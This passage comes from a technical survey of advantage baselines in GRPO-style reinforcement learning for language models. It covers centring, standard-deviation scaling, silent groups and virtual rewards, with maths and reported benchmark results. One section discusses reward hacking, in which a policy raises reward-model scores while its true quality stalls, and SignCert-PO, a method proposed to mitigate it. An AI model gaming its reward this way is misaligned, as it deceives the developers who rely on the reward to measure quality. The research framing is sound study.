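$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r + \beta)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i) + \frac{\beta}{G}\sum_i \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i).$$

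The first part is the ordinary centred update. The second is fine-tuning on all the responses, right and wrong, which pulls the policy towards the one that generated them. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets the second part as regularisation, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets it as pessimism about responses that the data doesn't cover. A positive constant reward causes the same drift when sampler and trainer differ. Here the drift is useful because it counteracts penalties that would otherwise keep pushing the policy further from the data.

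Arnal and colleagues conflict less with Le Roux and colleagues than it seems, because their methods limit penalties differently. Le Roux and colleagues use importance ratios that already stop old penalties from growing out of control, so they can give wrong answers more weight, whereas Arnal and colleagues have only the baseline to limit the penalties.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared the lowered baseline with GRPO on stale responses. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 48.4% with the lowered baseline and 46.4% with GRPO. The lowered baseline did better on four benchmarks, including MATH-500 (79.2% against 70.2%), but worse on AMC 2023 and the two AIME sets.

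### When right answers are rare

Another way to favour successes is to multiply the negative advantages by a factor $\alpha$ below 1. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) notes that when rewards are 1 and 0, this is closely related to shifting the baseline. For example, if the accuracy is 20%, centring gives advantages of 0.8 and −0.2. Halving the negative advantage has the same effect as lowering the baseline from 0.2 to about 0.11 and reducing the learning rate by a tenth.

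Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, justify such a factor by counting signs. If the policy is right with probability $p$ and a group has $N$ responses, the chances that a given response has a positive or a negative centred advantage are

$$p_+ = p\,(1 - p^{N-1}), \qquad p_- = (1-p)\,\big(1 - (1-p)^{N-1}\big).$$

A right answer has a positive advantage unless all the others in its group are right, and a wrong answer has a negative advantage unless all the others are wrong. With eight responses per group and an accuracy of 10%, 10% of responses have positive advantages, 47% have negative ones, and 43% have an advantage of zero because they are in groups with no right answer. As right answers become rarer, the ratio of negative to positive advantages approaches seven to one.

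Sana and colleagues argue that failures can therefore dominate the update. Their adaptive version sets $\alpha$ to the number of positive advantages in the batch divided by the number of negative ones, but never below 0.4 or above 1. This assumes that right and wrong responses contribute gradients of similar size. That assumption fails for centred rewards. If one of eight responses is right, its advantage is +0.875 and each wrong one has −0.125, so the seven failures together weigh exactly as much as the one success. Because the two sides already balance, reducing the penalties makes the total advantage positive, as a lower baseline would.

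The factor still helped in their experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find faults from 5G network data, subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. They also divided the loss by the mean response length instead of each response's own length.

| Weight on negative advantages ($\alpha$) | Final reward | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 225 |
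| 0.4 | 0.76 | 471 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 715 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 696 |
| Adaptive | 0.84 | 686 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.73 | 729 |

Without any penalties, the model stopped reasoning and guessed in about 16 tokens. With full penalties, it kept reasoning but earned almost the same reward. On Countdown, the adaptive version helped most early in training. With four numbers per puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached a reward of 0.54 after 200 steps with the adaptive version and 0.40 with GRPO, but both methods reached 0.58 after 1,000 steps.

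Sana and colleagues reduce the weight of wrong answers, whereas Zhu and colleagues reduce the weight of right ones to a tenth. The two recipes are more alike than they appear, because each corresponds to a baseline much closer to the model's accuracy than a baseline at the opposite extreme would be. For rewards of 1 and 0, Zhu and colleagues' weights correspond to a baseline of about 0.91, and their model was right on about two thirds of MATH problems before training and three quarters after it. For a model that is right 10% of the time, Sana and colleagues' $\alpha = 0.6$ corresponds to a baseline of about 0.06.

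## What does centring discard?

Suppose a reward model scores four replies to one prompt at −8, −9, −9 and −10, and four replies to another prompt at 10, 9, 9 and 8. The group means are −9 and 9, so centring gives both groups the same advantages of 1, 0, 0 and −1. If a negative reward means a reply is unacceptable, the update reinforces the least bad of four unacceptable replies as strongly as the best of four good ones.

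Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the exact on-policy gradient either, because probabilities must sum to one. If the policy can produce only the four bad replies, the right change is to move probability from the worst reply towards the least bad one.

### When the group misses a better reply

The reward level becomes informative when the policy can also produce a better reply. If we add a fifth reply with a reward of 10 and make all five equally likely, the policy's mean reward $\mu$ is −5.2. A group of four does not include the good reply 41% of the time. The table shows the logit changes, in units of the step size, for a group that contains each bad reply once, next to the average change over all possible groups.

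| Reply | Reward | Average over groups | This group, own mean (−9) subtracted | This group, true mean (−5.2) subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least bad | −8 | −0.56 | +0.25 | +0.06 |
| Middle (each of two) | −9 | −0.76 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Worst | −10 | −0.96 | −0.25 | −0.44 |
| Good, not sampled | 10 | +3.04 | 0 | +0.76 |

If all four sampled replies are worse than the policy's average, that is evidence that the policy can do better. Subtracting the policy's true mean reward makes all four advantages negative, and nearly all of the probability that these replies lose goes to the good reply that the group missed. Subtracting the group's own mean discards that evidence and leaves the good reply's probability unchanged.

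A value function or an average of past rewards for the same prompt could supply such a baseline. Neither helps if the policy has always done this badly, because the baseline would then be −9 and the advantages would again be 1, 0, 0 and −1. The evidence comes from comparing the group's rewards with the policy's usual reward, so it doesn't matter that the rewards are negative.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, isolate what the group's own mean hides. If $m$ is the group mean, the centred reward is

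$$r_i - m = (r_i - \mu) + (\mu - m).$$

The first term is the true advantage. When the group did worse than usual, the second term is positive and raises every advantage in the group, by 3.8 in the example. Garg and colleagues call this overestimation and note that it affects about half of all groups. In the other half, the term lowers every advantage. The errors balance over many groups because the good reply gets a large positive advantage whenever a group contains it. The expected update is still $(G-1)/G$ times the exact gradient, so centring discards evidence in single groups without changing the direction of the average update.

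### A fixed threshold for correctness

Garg and colleagues designed CoRPO so that failed responses never have a positive advantage. Its baseline is the group mean or a fixed correctness threshold, whichever is higher. With a threshold of 0, the four bad replies keep advantages of −8, −9, −9 and −10, while the four good ones still get 1, 0, 0 and −1.

Centring can give a failed response a positive advantage only when rewards are graded. When a checker gives 1 or 0, a wrong answer's reward can never exceed the group mean. Garg and colleagues therefore chose a task with four reward levels, in which Qwen3-8B rates two solutions to a problem to judge which is right. The reward is 1 or 0.5 if the right solution gets the higher rating and −1 or −2 if it does not. In one example, the model rated the wrong solution higher and received a reward of −1. The group mean was −1.125, so GRPO gave the response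 an advantage of +0.125, while CoRPO gave it an advantage of −1. In one early GRPO batch, 18% of the responses were failures with positive advantages.

On-policy, the threshold has little effect on the average update. A fixed baseline would have none, and switching between the threshold and the group mean adds an effect of order $1/G$. The threshold does change how each sample moves the policy. Early in training, the positive advantages contributed only about 0.3 times as much to CoRPO's loss as the negative ones, while under GRPO the two contributed equally. The bandit results of Chung and colleagues suggest that a higher baseline makes the policy less likely to commit early to whatever it has sampled.

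However, a threshold far above the policy's mean reward restores the shared sign that centring was meant to remove. In the example with rewards around −9, such a threshold leaves an offset of −9 in every advantage, along with the resulting noise. Garg and colleagues' rewards lie between −2 and 1, so their offset is small. A reward model with an arbitrary zero point has no natural threshold.

One model was trained to judge code and another to judge mathematics, then each was tested on both. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts, in per cent.

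| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Code | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Code | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the kind of problem it had trained on and slightly better on the other kind. The transfer gains were largest on problems of medium difficulty, at 4.1 and 4.7 points. Garg and colleagues interpret this as less overfitting, but the overall gains are no larger than the losses.

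### Silent groups

When all the rewards in a group are equal, the differences vanish and only the level is left, so centring discards everything. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$ and the checker gives 1 or 0, a group of $G$ responses is silent with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With eight responses per prompt, the chance that all receive the same reward is 66% at a success rate of 5% and under 1% at a success rate of 50%. Doubling the group to 16 lowers the chance at a 5% success rate to 44%. Centring gives every response in a group with identical rewards an advantage of zero, whether all are right or all are wrong, so the update does not distinguish a prompt the policy has mastered from one it cannot solve.

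Silent groups are common in practice. With 16 responses per prompt, *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that nearly 45% of groups had only wrong answers early in training, and about 35% did at the end. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28% to 45% of groups of eight were silent, depending on the model, and Bay and Yearick measured 44%.

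These groups contain less information about the gradient than their number suggests. Since $p$ is the total probability of the right responses, the scores $S$ of right and wrong responses satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[S\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{right}}] = \nabla p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong}}] = -\nabla p.$$

With a baseline $b$ from outside the group, correct responses contribute $(1-b)\nabla p$ to the average update and wrong ones contribute $b\,\nabla p$. If the success rate is 5% and the baseline equals it, wrong responses supply 5% of the average update. In groups of eight, about two thirds of the groups are all wrong, but their responses supply only $0.05 \times 0.95^7$, or about 3.5%, of the average update. A perfect outside baseline would therefore recover little from these groups. The larger loss is the computing time spent generating their responses.

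### Discarding silent groups

DAPO, an open-source training recipe from 2025, discards silent groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Silent groups contribute nothing to the update, so replacing them does not change the direction of the average update. Each update then includes more groups that contribute, which reduces noise, but the policy has to generate more responses.

He and colleagues compared DAPO's replacement of silent groups with dropping them, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 500 training problems and three random seeds. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 65.0% with ordinary GRPO, 67.1% with dropping and 68.3% with replacement. Replacement needed 1.8 times as much generation, as expected when only 54% of the generated responses ended up in an update.

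Another approach is to change where responses start, so that fewer groups have identical rewards and therefore no gradient after centring. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restarts the policy partway through a successful attempt when one or two of eight attempts succeeded, and partway through a failed one when six or seven succeeded. A controller adjusts the length of the reused part to bring the success rate near 50%, and only the newly generated tokens enter the loss. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, there is no attempt with the opposite outcome to reuse, so the method still discards the group.

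The comparison run also discarded silent groups. For Qwen3-14B on software-repair tasks, the restarts raised the average number of usable groups from 25.9 to 36.7 in a batch of 64. With restarts, the model matched the comparison run's best result of 27.4% in half the time, and its own best result was 29.5%. Part of the time saved came from not regenerating the reused steps. The method also changes what the policy trains on, because later stages of a task appear more often than they would in the policy's own attempts.

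### Adding imaginary rewards

Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, add one imaginary response with the maximum reward when they compute a group's mean and standard deviation, so that a group of all-wrong responses still produces a gradient. The imaginary response has no text and therefore no gradient of its own, so it affects the update only through the advantages of the real responses.

If $k$ of $G$ real responses are correct, adding a reward of 1 to the group raises the baseline from $k/G$ to $(k+1)/(G+1)$. In an all-wrong group of eight, the baseline becomes 0.11 instead of 0, so every response gets a negative advantage. In an all-correct group, the advantages remain zero because another 1 doesn't change the mean. In mixed groups, the higher baseline makes positive advantages smaller and negative ones larger in magnitude. The advantages of the real responses then sum to a negative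 number, so Nan and colleagues clip negative updates more tightly than positive ones to compensate.

The identity for right and wrong scores implies that penalising all-wrong groups pushes the policy, on average, along $\nabla p$, towards right answers. But if the policy has almost no chance of solving the prompt, $\nabla p$ is close to zero and the penalty adds little except noise. Nan and colleagues found that training could collapse with fixed advantages of −1 for wrong answers and 0.1 for right ones, the weights that had worked well for Zhu, Xia and colleagues. They also cite an experiment by Xiong and colleagues in which REINFORCE did much worse if it kept all-wrong groups without normalising the advantages. Either normalising the advantages or removing those groups brought its performance close to GRPO's.

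Nan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different combinations of their method's parts to separate their effects. They measured the area under the pass@$k$ curve for $k$ up to 256.

| Training | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.33 | 81.04 |
| Asymmetric clipping only | 28.48 | 81.22 |
| Imaginary reward only, without all-wrong groups | 29.56 | 83.85 |
| Imaginary reward and clipping, without all-wrong groups | 30.54 | 84.37 |
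| All of these, with all-wrong groups | 31.28 | 86.09 |

The all-wrong groups account for only a quarter of the gain on AIME and a third on AMC. The rest comes mainly from raising the baseline in groups that already had contrast. Adding more imaginary responses made the results worse, and the AIME figure fell to 28.85 with four of them. These results come from a single model.

He and colleagues add several virtual rewards, but only to silent groups and only when silence is common. The virtual rewards lie slightly above zero for an all-wrong group and below 1 for an all-right one. When the method applies and 40% of groups are silent, each silent group of eight receives six virtual rewards. Their formulas then give every response in an all-wrong group an advantage of about −0.73 and every response in an all-right group about +0.73. Within each group the advantages again share a sign, but on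 average both kinds of group push the policy towards right answers.

In the comparison with the discarding methods, virtual rewards reached 74.1% on MATH-500 without extra generation. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, applying them only to all-wrong groups raised accuracy from 58.6% to 63.2%, applying them only to all-right groups raised it to 60.8%, and applying them to both raised it to 67.2%.

On GSM8K, however, five of the six models did worse after training with virtual rewards than before any reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 86.3% to 69.7% with virtual rewards and to 65.3% with ordinary GRPO. Some of the advantage over GRPO may therefore come from lowering accuracy less. He and colleagues also show that the share of silent groups in the first 100 steps explains 62% of the variation in final accuracy across 245 runs. But those runs differed in model size, group size and problem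 difficulty, which also affect accuracy in other ways.

### Rewards that depend on the whole group

For some goals, the reward scores the whole group of responses rather than each one. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained a model to sample from a distribution stated in the prompt. When asked to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 68%. It takes many draws to judge whether samples match a distribution, so the obvious reward is one number shared by the whole group. Centring then makes every advantage zero, however good or bad the match was.

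Splitting 256 responses into four subgroups and centring their rewards across the subgroups restored a signal but did not reduce the error. What worked was a separate reward for each response,

$$2\,\big(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big),$$

where $q(x_i)$ is the target probability of the response's outcome and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is that outcome's frequency among the other responses. Rare outcomes earn more than overproduced ones, and training lowered the probability of heads to 4%. Because each reward now depends on the rest of the group, centring does more than rescale the average update. It also adds a term of order $1/G$ that concentrates the policy on fewer outcomes, though with 64 responses the effect on the best attainable distribution is small.

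Majority voting is another reward of this kind. When no reference answers exist, training code can give 1 to each response that agrees with the group's most common answer and 0 to the rest. The policy then becomes more likely to give that answer, whether or not it is correct. Centring seems useful when all the responses agree, because it sets every advantage to zero. Without a baseline, the rewards of 1 would make the unanimous answer still more likely.

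Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculated that the self-reinforcement survives anyway. For groups of three and two possible answers, of which the first has probability $p$, the average push on the first answer's logit without centring is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

and all of it comes from unanimous groups. With centring, those groups are silent, but groups that split two to one now have an average push of $\tfrac{2}{3}F$. At $p = 0.8$, the first answer wins 38% of votes by two to one and loses only 10% that way. Each split moves the logit by 2/9 towards the winner, which gives an average of 0.064, compared with 0.096 without centring.

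For groups of five, the same calculation gives four fifths of the uncentred push, matching the usual factor of $(G-1)/G$. If the code also divides by the standard deviation, the push for groups of three is 1.41 times the uncentred one. Centring therefore removes the push from a unanimous vote, but on average it hardly slows self-reinforcement.

Ding also simulated many problems that share a parameter. Each problem's own parameter receives only a small part of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives signal from every problem. With enough problems, a chance imbalance in the shared parameter grows until the policy gives the same answer to every problem. The majority-vote reward approaches 1 as accuracy falls to chance. With groups of three, GRPO collapsed at the same number of problems as REINFORCE without a baseline. Ding reproduced the collapse in a small Transformer trained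 with REINFORCE, but did not test pretrained language models.

### Reward errors that flip an advantage's sign

Once centring has removed the level, the sign of an advantage depends on small differences that a reward model may get wrong. Suppose four replies have true rewards of 7.4, 7.1, 7.0 and 6.5. Their mean is 7.0, so the second reply has an advantage of +0.1. If the reward model gives it 6.9 instead of 7.1, its advantage becomes −0.05, and the third reply's advantage rises from 0 to +0.05. A large error in one reward can also change the signs of the other replies' advantages. If the reward model gives the last reply 10.5 instead of 6.5, the mean rises to 8.0 and the three better replies have negative advantages.

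Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that such flips often cause reward hacking, in which the policy earns ever higher rewards from the reward model while its true quality stalls or falls. They ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip each sign. A typical reward model computes a vector of features $h$ for each response and multiplies it by a weight vector $w$. With group centring, the advantage is $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's mean feature vector. The smallest change in $w$ that can bring this to zero has length

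$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}.$$

A response close to the mean reward but with unusual features has a small $\Delta_j$, so the sign of its advantage is fragile. SignCert-PO, the method Ono and colleagues propose, multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. Robust advantages stay almost the same, fragile ones shrink, and those with $\Delta_j$ below $\epsilon$ change sign. Ono and colleagues set $\epsilon$ so that a chosen fraction of each batch changes sign, which was 40% in one set of runs. After this scaling, the advantages in a group no longer sum to zero.

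A stronger model served as the judge of true quality, and a smaller reward model was trained on its preferences. The table shows the percentage of the policy's outputs that the judge preferred to a human-written reference. Dr. GRPO centres the rewards without scaling them.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 | 47.0 |
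| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 | 78.3 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 | 48.6 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. On the instruction tasks, training with Dr. GRPO made both models worse, while SignCert-PO improved them. The gains were largest when the reward model was trained on little preference data. Ono and colleagues tuned every method using the judge's win rate, which a developer without access to true quality could not do. SignCert-PO still needed a penalty for distance from the reference model, because quality collapsed when the penalty was very weak.

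The evidence that flipped signs are the cause is less direct. During training with Dr. GRPO, the reward model and the judge disagreed more and more often about the sign of the advantage, and with SignCert-PO they disagreed less. The reward model was also more accurate at the same distance from the starting policy, so staying close to the start does not fully explain the difference. But the update is linear in the advantage, so a reward error of 0.2 changes the update by the same amount whether or not the sign flips. A flip close to the mean does little harm by itself, since the advantage is small before and after it. SignCert-PO changes the size of every advantage as well as the sign of some, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

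## What does dividing by the standard deviation discard?

Suppose three responses to one prompt have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and three responses to another prompt have rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Centring gives (−0.5, 0, 0.5) for the first prompt and (−0.05, 0, 0.05) for the second. The standard deviations are 0.41 and 0.041, so dividing by them turns both groups into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The division discards the size of the differences between rewards, after centring has already discarded their level.

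If the rewards come from a reward model trained on comparisons, their zero point is arbitrary, but the size of the difference between two rewards is meaningful because the loss converts it into a predicted preference. A difference of 1 predicts that people prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time, while a difference of 0.1 predicts 52%. Dividing by each group's standard deviation makes the update treat a near-tie in one group like a clear preference in another.

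### One divisor for the batch or one for each group

Dividing all the centred rewards in a batch by the same number changes the length of the policy-gradient part of the update but not its direction. In the example, the standard deviation of all six centred rewards is 0.29. Dividing by it gives advantages of ±1.72 for the widely spread group and ±0.17 for the narrow one, so the ratio between them stays ten to one.

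Dividing by the standard deviation has nearly the same effect as changing the learning rate, and Adam cancels most of a constant factor. But the divisor varies from batch to batch, so updates become relatively larger when rewards become more uniform. Dividing the advantages also changes the relative weight of GRPO's penalty for distance from the reference model, because the penalty is a separate term that the code does not divide.

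Dividing by each group's standard deviation multiplies each prompt's update by a different number. In the example, this raises the narrow group's weight tenfold relative to the other group's. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, notes that reinforcement learning code more commonly normalises over a whole batch, which avoids this reweighting.

### The update for right and wrong answers

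When a checker gives 1 or 0, the effect of the divisor has an exact form. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses in a group are right, with $k$ between 1 and $G-1$. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Each right response has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$, and each wrong one has $-k/(G\sigma)$. Let $\bar s_+$ be the mean score (gradient of log-probability) of the right responses and $\bar s_-$ that of the wrong ones. The right responses make up a share $k/G$ of the group, so when the code averages advantage times score over the group, $\bar s_+$ gets the factor

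$$\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{G-k}{G\sigma} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma} = \sigma.$$

By the same arithmetic, $\bar s_-$ gets the factor $-\sigma$. The group's update is therefore σ times the difference $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$.

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the same calculation gives $\sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$. Either way, the update moves the policy away from the wrong responses and towards the right ones, and only the multiplier differs. The table shows the multiplier for groups of eight.

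| Right answers | Scaled advantages (right / wrong) | Multiplier with scaling, σ | Multiplier without, σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 | +1.29 / −0.77 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An evenly split group has the largest multiplier under both rules. Without scaling, its multiplier is 2.3 times that of a group with one right answer, and scaling reduces this ratio to 1.5. The multipliers for five, six and seven right answers equal those for three, two and one.

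Bay and Yearick describe σ as the size of the update, which is true if $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ always has the same length, as in their model with one parameter per prompt. In a language model, the mean of several scores tends to be shorter than a single score, because averaging cancels much of what differs between responses. If all the scores have equal length and are orthogonal, the squared length of $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ is proportional to $G/\big(k(G-k)\big)$. This exactly offsets the factor $\sigma^2$ in the squared length of the update, so every group with mixed results produces an update of the same length.

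This also holds for graded rewards under the same assumption, because the squares of the scaled advantages always sum to $G$. The update has the same length for a group of near-ties as for a group with large differences in quality.

### The arcsine objective

Averaging the identity over many groups shows what scaled training maximises. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the average score of a right response is $\nabla p/p$ and that of a wrong response is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. Their difference is $\nabla p/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. In a large group, σ is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the average update approaches

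$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

Centring alone gives $\nabla p$ multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, so training maximises the average success rate over prompts. If the advantages are also divided by the standard deviation and groups are large, training instead maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Bay and Yearick credit this large-group result to Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng.

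Statisticians have long used the same function to stabilise variance. The success rate observed in $G$ attempts has variance $p(1-p)/G$, which depends on $p$. The arcsine transform makes the variance roughly $1/G$ for any $p$ not too close to 0 or 1.

The slope of the transform, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% therefore increases the arcsine objective about 1.9 times as much as raising it from 50% to 55%. Both average accuracy and the arcsine objective are highest when the policy solves every prompt. Before then, an update can raise one objective and lower the other, because prompts share the model's parameters and an update that helps one prompt can hurt another. Suppose an update would raise one prompt from 5% to 6% and lower another from 50% to 48%. Average accuracy would fall, but the arcsine objective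 would rise, because the first prompt's gain of 0.044 exceeds the second's loss of 0.040.

### How strong is the reweighting in practice?

The limit overstates the effect at commonly used group sizes. When a prompt has a low success rate, most of its groups have rewards that are all equal, so their update is zero and scaling cannot enlarge it. The next table gives the factor that multiplies $\nabla p$ in the average update.

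| Success rate | Centring only, 8 responses | Scaling, 8 responses | Scaling, unlimited responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 5% | 0.88 | 2.47 | 4.59 |
| 1% | 0.88 | 2.61 | 10.05 |

With eight responses per prompt, improving a prompt with a 5% success rate counts only 1.3 times as much as improving one at 50%, compared with 2.3 times in the limit of large groups. As the success rate approaches zero, the factor approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.6 for eight responses and 7.9 for 64. Larger groups therefore strengthen the reweighting.

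Bay and Yearick estimated how much dividing by the standard deviation increases the share of the total gradient that comes from extreme problems, meaning those with a success rate below 10% or above 90%. They used the success rates of Llama 3.1 8B over 64 attempts at each of the 215,608 mathematics problems in Big-Math. In the large-group limit, the division raises the share from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the share was 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it.

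The same simulation had 6,000 prompts with one parameter each. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start had an average success rate of 0.99 with scaling and 0.88 without. The reweighting may not explain the whole gap, because σ is never more than 0.5 for these rewards, so dividing by it at least doubles every update. This speeds up learning unless a lower learning rate compensates. The prompts also share no parameters, so the simulation leaves out the conflicts between prompts that make the choice of objective matter.

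*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the divisor in language-model training with groups of eight. Among groups that were not silent, $1/\sigma$ averaged 2.84 for hard prompts and 2.43 for easy ones, which gave the hard prompts 17% more weight. But the hard prompts produced a usable update on an average of only 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for the easy ones, and the extra weight made up for only a small part of this gap.

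### Is the reweighting a bias?

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a "question-level difficulty bias". It is a bias relative to average accuracy, which the paper assumes is the goal. A developer who cares more about progress on hard prompts might prefer the arcsine objective, but it gives prompts that the policy solves 95% of the time as much extra weight as those it solves 5% of the time. Dividing by σ has this effect because σ is the same whether one or seven of eight answers are right.

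Dr. GRPO removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation and by response length. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with each algorithm, then evaluated both models on five mathematics benchmarks. Under both algorithms, responses grew longer as the training reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this continued growth and made wrong answers on the benchmarks substantially shorter. They conclude that Dr. GRPO uses fewer tokens while preserving reasoning performance.

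These results provide little evidence about scaling. The experiment changed both divisions together, and removing the division by response length could explain the shorter responses on its own, because that division weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. Accuracy, which the difficulty bias should affect, stayed about the same.

Scaling also changes the size of the advantages without removing their bias in groups that are not silent. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the advantages in these groups are wrong on average. At a success rate of 5%, a wrong answer's true advantage is −0.05. In groups of eight with at least one right answer, its average centred advantage is about −0.145, because such groups did better than usual. When silent groups, where the advantage is zero, are included, the average in centred training is 7/8 of the true advantage.

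### When scaling changes the direction

When rewards are either 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts but not the direction of that prompt's average update. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves this for on-policy training with any group of at least two responses, and gives an example with graded rewards where the direction does change.

When a group has two responses with different rewards, the mean lies halfway between the rewards and the standard deviation is half their difference, so the better response always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1. Rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 100, because dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the difference and keeps only its sign.

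In the example, the policy chooses among three equally likely answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The mean reward is 4/3, so the exact gradient lowers the logit of the middle answer. When advantages are divided by the standard deviation in groups of two, the middle answer has the higher reward in a pair as often as the lower one, so its average logit change is zero. The table adds a second set of rewards, in which the middle answer is almost as good as the best.

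| Rewards | Exact gradient | Average update with scaling, groups of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | (−0.44, −0.11, 0.56) | (−0.22, 0, 0.22) |
| 0, 9, 10 | (−2.11, 0.89, 1.22) | (−0.22, 0, 0.22) |

The middle answer's logit should fall slightly in the first case and rise strongly in the second, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the same update in both. Changing the learning rate cannot correct this, because the two vectors in each row point in different directions. With centring alone, groups of two would give exactly half the vector in the middle column.

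Dividing by the standard deviation can change the gradient's direction because the standard deviation depends on which answers the policy sampled. A group with rewards of 9 and 10 has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it enlarges the group's update until it counts as much as that of a group with rewards of 0 and 10. When answers are marked only right or wrong, this doesn't harm the direction, because every mixed group compares the same two kinds of response. With graded rewards, different groups compare different pairs, so the division changes how much each comparison counts.

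In larger groups, dividing by the standard deviation preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, as well as their order. But the standard deviation still varies from group to group, so the average update generally differs in direction from the exact gradient.

### Noise when the true differences shrink

Rewards often contain errors, either from an inaccurate reward model or from luck in the task. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 and are independent of true quality. The table shows how much of a typical advantage comes from true differences in quality and how much comes from error.

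| Spread of true quality | Centring only: true / error | Scaling: true / error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 1.00 |

Scaling changes how much a noisy group counts relative to other groups, but not the ratio of signal to noise within a group, since it divides both by the same number. A group whose responses are nearly equal in quality adds little to the update when rewards are only centred, but as much as any other group when they are also scaled, even though almost all of its contribution is noise. As a policy improves and its responses become more alike, more groups have this problem.

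In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) examined low-variance prompts in the training of agents, models that act over several turns. They sorted prompts into six equal buckets by reward variance and measured the gradient from each. The part of the gradient from rewards grew with the variance. The part from the distance penalty and entropy bonus was the same in every bucket, so its share of the gradient was largest where reward variance was low. They argue that updates on low-variance prompts lead the model to reason in the same fixed templates whatever the prompt.

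It is unclear how much reward gradient remains at very low reward variance, because the paper's descriptions of its own measurement conflict. In the figure's caption, the gradients are substantial but carry almost no useful signal, while in the main text they nearly vanish. Only the caption's version fits noise amplification. The paper's main derivation bounds the reward gradient by a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards, but it uses advantages that haven't been divided by that standard deviation. GRPO's division cancels the factor, so the bound no longer forces the gradient to shrink as the variance falls.

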